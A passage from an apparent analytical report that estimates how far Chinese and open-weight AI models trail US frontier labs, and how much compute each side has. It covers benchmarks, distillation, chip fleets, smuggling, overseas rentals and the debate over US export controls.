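- Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months in October 2026.
- Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall and at least four.

The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October so that 60% of it depends on private questions or answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader also grew, from 3 points to 12.

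Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The gap was widest on scientific research tasks and very hard academic questions. On the academic questions, Kimi got 37% and Opus 68%. Kimi beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The release of Fable 5.2 then widened the overall gap to 19 points.

Scores also depend on how much compute a model uses to answer. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task at its highest setting. Part of a leader's margin in these rankings therefore comes from inference compute, which a lab with a large fleet of chips can offer more easily.

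The lag on general tests has shrunk since 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, estimates that it peaked at 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026. V3 did better in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, with a composite score of 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. All these comparisons start from a leader's public release, but leading labs may have had the same abilities internally for some time before that.

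### What followers get from others

Once a leading lab releases a model that reasons step by step, followers know the approach works and can concentrate on it. DeepSeek-R1 was an example of such a quick response, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. By contrast, Moonshot built Kimi K3 by scaling up known ingredients, such as data, architecture and training environments, with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI.

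Published methods help too. Moonshot changed how each layer of a model draws on the outputs of earlier layers, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that in one experiment the change gave the same performance with 20% less training compute. Kimi K3 uses this method, but labs with larger fleets can adopt it too, as they can DeepSeek's methods.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders. The follower sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. This replaces some of the most expensive parts of post-training, such as writing good examples and finding out which behaviour to reward. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers cost $400,000, or 7% of the rental cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

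It is uncertain how much Moonshot relied on distillation. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but explains nowhere near all of its quality, and that K3 performs about as well as expected for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) points to K3's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics as a possible sign of distillation. This is plausible because a model trained on another model's answers improves most on the kinds of tasks those answers cover, but a developer could produce the same pattern by choosing different training data.

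Distillation also can't take a follower past the model it copies. To go further, the follower needs its own reinforcement learning, which takes chips. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, keeping K3's size and running large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions turn out, K3.1 Pro's margin over the average model was 5.1%, up from 0.9% for K3. It ranked 13th overall and first among open-weight models.

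### Labs with plenty of chips that still trail

Meta is the clearest evidence that compute alone doesn't explain the difference between labs. Its Muse Wonder scored 44, 21 points below Fable 5.2 and 2 below Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Muse Wonder's training run lasted 90 days on the number of chips guessed above, it used between 2.4 × 10²⁶ and 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 11 to 31 times as much as K3's pre-training.

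Two facts make the comparison less stark, though neither is likely to account for the 21-point gap. First, the 44 is the standard version's score. The stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, had the best result of any model in October on one of the index's nine tests, answering questions about PDF documents. Second, Meta seems to aim for low cost, and Artificial Analysis found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offered the best score available at some price per task.

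xAI is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Musk said in November 2026 that the company's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, though he expected Grok 5 to pass Opus within two or three months. Despite its huge site, xAI had the smallest fleet of the five at the end of 2025, and SpaceX has since leased out more than half of its GPUs.

A lab can lead in an important skill with half its rival's chips, at least for a while, though no lab has yet done so with a tenth. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e, slightly more than half of OpenAI's fleet, yet OpenAI apparently considered Anthropic's Sonnet model the better coder.

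Several followers face no export limits. Raschka (2026) records in *AA Intelligence Index* that Mistral Large 4 scored 26, well below the 32 of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, almost three times Kimi's lag at release. Ergo uses about 55 billion parameters per token, close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion, so Amazon seems to have chosen a follower-sized run despite having the chips for a much larger one. If Ergo trained on as much text as V4-Pro, pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

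Newer American labs are further back for now. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Inkling 2 Mini, from the start-up Thinking Machines, at 20, though it is a small model not meant as a flagship. Thinking Machines has a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. Most of its peers will have far less. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, gives median forecasts of 0.12 gigawatts for Reflection AI and 0.21 for Discovery Loop, founded in August 2026 by former Google researchers including Jeff Dean. Discovery Loop's figure is close to the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2023, although Rubin chips do far more arithmetic with the same power.

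These cases suggest that a large fleet is close to necessary for leading but not sufficient. A large fleet is also partly a result of leading, because labs with the best models earn the most and can rent more chips. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic has been adding capacity because demand for Claude is growing fast.

### The scale needed to follow and to lead

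To stay three to six months behind the frontier in 2026, a lab needed a pre-training run of between about 10²⁵ FLOP (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Kimi K3). A run of K3's size would take 10,000 H100s 73 days. If the final run uses a fifth of a programme's chip time, the whole programme would take those chips a year. Serving users and doing more reinforcement learning can easily double or triple the requirement. A reasonable range for a fast follower is **10,000 to 50,000 H100e**, which includes DeepSeek's reported 20,000.

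The low end assumes good engineers, access to a stronger model's outputs, and leading labs that keep releasing models to learn from. Mistral's score shows that freedom to buy chips does not guarantee a close third or fourth place. The range also rises as the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI found that their compute grew 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a follower would need a run of 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 to stay equally far behind in compute.

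Taking the lead required a final training run of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 35% of 16-bit peak, a run that size occupies 190,000 to 480,000 H100e for 90 days, while the lab also runs experiments and serves users. The three labs at the top in November 2026 had started the year with **about 1.2 to 1.7 million H100e** each. If their fleets have grown as fast as OpenAI's compute budget, they now have about 3.5 to 5 million each. Meta started the year with about a million, near the bottom of the leaders' starting range but not clearly outside it.

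At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, a follower's 10,000 to 50,000 chips cost $175 million to $880 million a year to rent, and a million chips cost $17.5 billion. Few companies can pay the larger amount unless they sell a leading model or have another large business to fund it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

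## How large the effective compute gap is

The American lead in compute is between about 4:1 and about 250:1, depending on whether the comparison is between sites, labs or whole countries. The effective compute gap is the ratio between the compute each side can use, after adjusting for weaker chips, rented and smuggled chips, and chips used for other work. Some of these adjustments widen the gap and others narrow it.

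### Site against site

In August 2026, Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much compute as Huawei's Horinger site, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The latest estimate for Colossus 2 raises that to 18 times.

Those ratios compare peak speeds, but Huawei's Ascend chips reach less of their peak in training than Nvidia's do. Cunningham estimated that matching one GB300 takes about five Ascend 950DTs on peak arithmetic but eight to ten in real training. The H100e count already includes the factor of five, so adjusting for real training multiplies the ratios by a further 1.6 to 2 (8/5 to 10/5). The 14:1 ratio becomes 22:1 to 27:1, and the 18:1 ratio becomes 29:1 to 36:1.

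Horinger runs the older Ascend 910B and 910C, not the chip the factor comes from. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 offers a check on the older chips. If it used 910Cs, they averaged about 170 trillion useful operations a second per H100e. DeepSeek's H800s and Meta's H100s averaged about 340 trillion over whole runs, which gives a factor of 2, the top of Cunningham's range.

The compute ratio between two sites can depend heavily on identifying their chips correctly. When Epoch AI revised its estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site, Colossus 2's lead over it rose from 11:1 to 46:1. The Ascend factor doesn't apply to Zhangbei because its H20s run Nvidia's software, but a training run there would have to link more than 200,000 slow chips. For serving users, an H20 is arguably worth a full H100, which narrows the gap to about 7:1.

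The largest sites open to Chinese labs may be outside China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) counts about 700,000 H100e added between January and October at sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks and links to such tenants, so they average at least 220,000 H100e each.

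| Site with Chinese users | H100e | Colossus 2's lead | Lead after the Ascend factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei (H20) | 32,000 | 46× | does not apply |
| Horinger (Ascend) | 81,000 | 18× | 29 to 36× |
| Bayin Ulanqab (Ascend) | 123,000 | 12× | 19 to 24× |
| Average of the three Johor sites (Nvidia) | at least 220,000 | at most 7× | does not apply |

xAI can't train on all of Colossus 2 either, since SpaceX has leased out more than half of its GPUs. If half of Colossus 2 belongs to tenants, every ratio in the table halves for xAI's own use.

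### Lab against lab

DeepSeek reportedly had the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs in mid-2026. The three leading American labs probably have 3.5 to 5 million H100e each now, or 175 to 250 times as much. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had a twentieth of the US labs' compute, which would put an American lab at 400,000 H100e, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. He may have been using an older figure, or counting only compute used for research and training.

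DeepSeek is a small company, though, and ByteDance is much more comparable to OpenAI or Google. ByteDance is probably the "leading short-form video platform" that brings in 69% of the revenue of DayOne, the operator of the two largest Johor sites, according to ChinaTalk. If ByteDance has half to two-thirds of the roughly 1.2 million H100e that Chinese firms rent in large clusters, it has 600,000 to 800,000, and a leading American lab has only 4 to 8 times as much. That share is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the chips ByteDance owns in China and doesn't account for the many chips it needs for recommending videos.

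Claude Mythos 5's final training run took an estimated 23 to 60 times as much compute as Kimi K3's pre-training.

### Country against country

In Pilz and colleagues' 2025 dataset, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of known AI supercomputers and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites almost the same split and reports that the think tank RAND thought the American lead in high-performance GPU clusters could be as much as tenfold.

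Newer estimates of ownership show a much larger gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. The combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. By these estimates, the five American companies own about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies combined.

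Estimates of China's share fell from 15% to 5% in under a year because they count different things. Pilz and colleagues added up known supercomputers by location, while Epoch AI traces chip sales to their buyers and leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rent abroad. In April 2026 ChinaTalk tried to count every source of China's compute. The table adds these sources one at a time and compares each running total with the five American companies' 71% of roughly 20 million H100e.

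| Chinese compute included | H100e | Lead of the five US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 31× |
| plus Chinese-made chips | 1,360,000 | 10× |
| plus smuggled chips | 1,820,000 | 8× |
| plus rented chips abroad | 2,840,000 | 5× |
| same total, Chinese-made chips marked down for training | 2,400,000 to 2,500,000 | 6× |

Smuggling and renting together halve the gap. The Ascend factor matters much less here than it did at Horinger, because Chinese-made chips are only about a third of the total. The American figure omits companies such as CoreWeave and xAI, so the true lead is somewhat larger.

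The estimates in the first two rows are the most reliable. Tao reports that IDC, a market research firm, projected 1,037 exaFLOP/s of 16-bit capacity in China by the end of 2025, equal to about 1.05 million H100s. ChinaTalk's count of legal and Chinese-made chips is 30% higher.

Smuggling is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first, on the export side, adds up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, and assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling is reported or prosecuted. This gives a median of 530,000. The second, on the Chinese side, multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of 700,000. The 660,000 estimate exceeds ChinaTalk's 452,000 largely because it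 assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. Using 660,000 lowers the final ratio in the table only from 5.0 to 4.7.

The estimates for rented chips differ even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) starts with the 20 million H100e sold since 2022 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that American labs use. That leaves about 9 million, which is the most that Chinese companies could be renting. The deals that journalists have documented total about 670,000, and King thinks the actual number is probably close to that. ChinaTalk's median estimate in April was 1.03 million.

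By November, ChinaTalk had a new model in which renting supplies about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what Chinese labs can use for frontier training. It counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable for frontier training and put the rented ones at about 1.2 million H100e, though it calls its numbers illustrative. These shares imply about 3.6 million H100e in large clusters and 6 million overall. The 6 million may be too high, because this year's Huawei chips and the new capacity in Johor and Batam account for only about 1.6 million of the increase since April.

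### What happens if the supply changes

The American total has grown quickly too. Nvidia's shipments for 2026 come to about 23 million H100e, which would bring the world's stock to at least 43 million. If the five American companies kept their 71% share, they would own about 30 million, again five times China's total. The table starts from these totals and varies the supply of H200s and rented chips. It counts every approved chip, including AMD's, as one H100e and assumes they all go into large clusters.

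| Scenario | All Chinese compute | US lead | In large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting continues, almost no H200s arrive | 6.0 million | 5.0× | 3.6 million |
| Renting continues, all 880,000 approved chips arrive | 6.9 million | 4.4× | 4.5 million |
| Renting ends, almost no H200s arrive | 4.8 million | 6.3× | 2.4 million |
| Renting ends, all approved chips arrive | 5.7 million | 5.3× | 3.3 million |
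| Renting continues, 3 million H200s arrive | 9.0 million | 3.3× | 6.6 million |

Of the changes now possible, ending the rentals would have the largest effect. It would remove a third of the compute in large clusters, while delivering every approved chip would add about a quarter. The rented chips are also better for training. ChinaTalk cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell use in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Those labs can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling.

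Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Blackwell B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In 90 days at 35% utilisation, those chips could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, more than four times the compute used to pre-train Kimi K3.

The last row is a scenario that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned about. Three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. This is unlikely, because Washington approved only a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell and Beijing blocked most of those. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have had nearly the same effect as doubling the rentals. The US Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without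 acting on them.

Whether the rentals end depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk measures the effect of the November rule by how much later China will reach a given level of compute in large clusters. By the end of 2028, each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay. Stopping somewhat more than half would cause the six-month delay in the article's title, and stopping all of it would cause a delay of nearly a year. If the rule stopped only half of the rentals, China would lose about 600,000 H100e, less than it would gain from the approved chips.

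The biggest opening is the exemption for recommender systems, which ByteDance could plausibly claim for much of its Johor capacity. Chris McGuire said a broad reading would make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese firms are also looking for ways into American and European data centres through local companies with no obvious link to China. The people in the industry who described this said clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find that way.

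The rule is already having some effect. Bankers are reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use. Shortly before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

The rule could also slow the future growth of China's compute. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress expected renting to supply 24% of China's compute at the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, The Vanguard USA reports. Even if much of that is for networking, it represents hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips. Nvidia replied that its backlog would absorb the loss, which means other customers would get the chips. Most of Nvidia's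 largest customers are American, so the gap would widen because American companies would have more compute as well as China having less.

Because of the rule's stricter checks on factories, TSMC and Samsung have also begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Chinese phone makers. ChinaTalk's model does not include these pauses. In its April count, Chinese designers other than Huawei accounted for only about 200,000 H100e, so even a complete halt would change today's total very little. The effect could be larger in later years.

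### Chips that are busy serving users

The gap in compute for developing models depends partly on how much of each country's compute goes to serving users. In a second article in April, ChinaTalk estimated China's compute from its workloads. Serving chatbots, businesses, recommendation systems and surveillance would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. ChinaTalk assumed that inference chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000 H100e. Training would need another 128,000, or 23% of the combined total. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training. If those shares are typical, the gap in compute for developing models is about 2.2 times the gap in total compute.

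Both of ChinaTalk's April articles estimated 2.8 million H100e for China, but their agreement is weak evidence because the second estimate depends heavily on an assumption. It assumes that only a fifth of all Chinese chips are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation or idle between runs. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million.

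ChinaTalk's training figure is probably too low because it is based on DeepSeek-V3, and Chinese labs' needs have grown since then. ChinaTalk started with V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours, added half for suspected under-reporting, and scaled that up to cover about 20 labs and several other kinds of model, which gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. OpenAI alone had about 13 times as many for research and training in 2025. But Kimi K3's pre-training would have taken about 17.5 million H100-hours, four times the adjusted figure for V3.

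Demand from users is growing faster still. ChinaTalk cites fivefold annual growth in worldwide token use. If that holds in China, serving users in late 2026 would take about 2.2 million H100e, more than a third of the 6 million. Huawei's chips can do much of this work, which frees the Nvidia chips for training. Losing the rented Blackwells would therefore hurt more than their share of the total suggests.

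### What better methods make up for

The compute of the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, so a run 23 to 60 times smaller than Mythos 5's is about 2 to 2.75 years behind. On tests, the best Chinese models trail by between two and ten months. Better methods, lessons from the leaders' work and distillation have to account for the difference.

Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold efficiency gain for K3 would shrink the gap from 23–60 times to 9–24 times only if American labs had made no similar progress. A published method lowers the compute a follower needs, but it doesn't change the ratio between the two countries, because labs in both can use it.

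### Whether the export controls work

Supporters argue that the controls are widening the gap. Epoch AI finds that China's share of the world's compute has fallen over time, and King judges that the controls appear to be working on the whole, with China projected to own less than 5% as much compute as America in 2026. Chinese labs also behave as if they are short of chips. Hindustan Times reports that they still use Nvidia hardware for the intensive early stage of training and went to Malaysia and Indonesia to get it. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of Chinese labs in May, argues that shortages are holding the labs back and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as China's whole AI industry. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, just below the bottom of ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for China, so the estimate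 is possible but probably a little generous to OpenAI.

The weakness in this case is that Beijing now imposes some of the restrictions itself, as the H200s held up in Hong Kong show. A falling Chinese share therefore doesn't measure the effect of US policy alone, and American companies' enormous spending would have lowered the share too. The rental rule will be the best test, since Beijing has no policy against renting. If the rented clusters close and the lag on private benchmarks then grows beyond its current eight to ten months, the controls will have done what their supporters hope.

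Opponents reply that the controls push China toward its own chips and leaner models. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese chips will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market this year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened, and that developers increasingly tune their models for those chips. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) argues that openly published models let Chinese labs stay close to the frontier despite their lack of compute, because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. A Hindustan Times article cites people familiar with the work as saying that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips.

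For now, memory limits Huawei more than manufacturing capacity does, and software is another limit. Huawei might have enough manufacturing capacity to expand, since SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that large increases in Ascend output would take less than half of the advanced capacity at SMIC, its manufacturer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years whenever they can get them, though they can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

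It's also unclear how much of the shift the controls caused. In testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed China's focus on efficiency and wide adoption both to shortages of compute and capital and to Beijing's own priorities. The events of 2026 also suggest that the controls were only part of the cause. Chinese chips gained market share that year even though Washington had loosened its limits on sales, and Beijing kept H200s out partly to help domestic chips. V5 would be strong evidence for opponents of the controls if DeepSeek pre-trained it on Ascends and it came within a few months of the best American models. Their case will look much weaker if DeepSeek returns to Nvidia chips, as it did after the failed attempt to train R2.

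Others think total compute matters more than who has the best single model. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China and a group of advanced economies around the G7 as level in AI models, while the G7 group dominates in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. On this view, matching a model takes one training run on perhaps 10,000 H100s for a few months, but a country needs millions of chips to run that model for everyone who wants it. Total compute also limits how many experiments a lab can try. ChinaTalk points out that even a stolen or distilled model needs chips before anyone can use it at scale.

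Open models complicate this argument. When Moonshot or Alibaba publishes a model's weights, companies in other countries can run it on their own chips, so Chinese models can spread without Chinese compute to run them. Luong counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. But the developer earns little from a copy that runs on somebody else's servers.

If total compute is what matters, Chinese labs should increasingly have to ration access, raise prices or delay training as they gain users, even while their best models score well. If open weights and cheap inference chips are enough, Chinese models should keep gaining users abroad even while China's share of the world's chips stays small.
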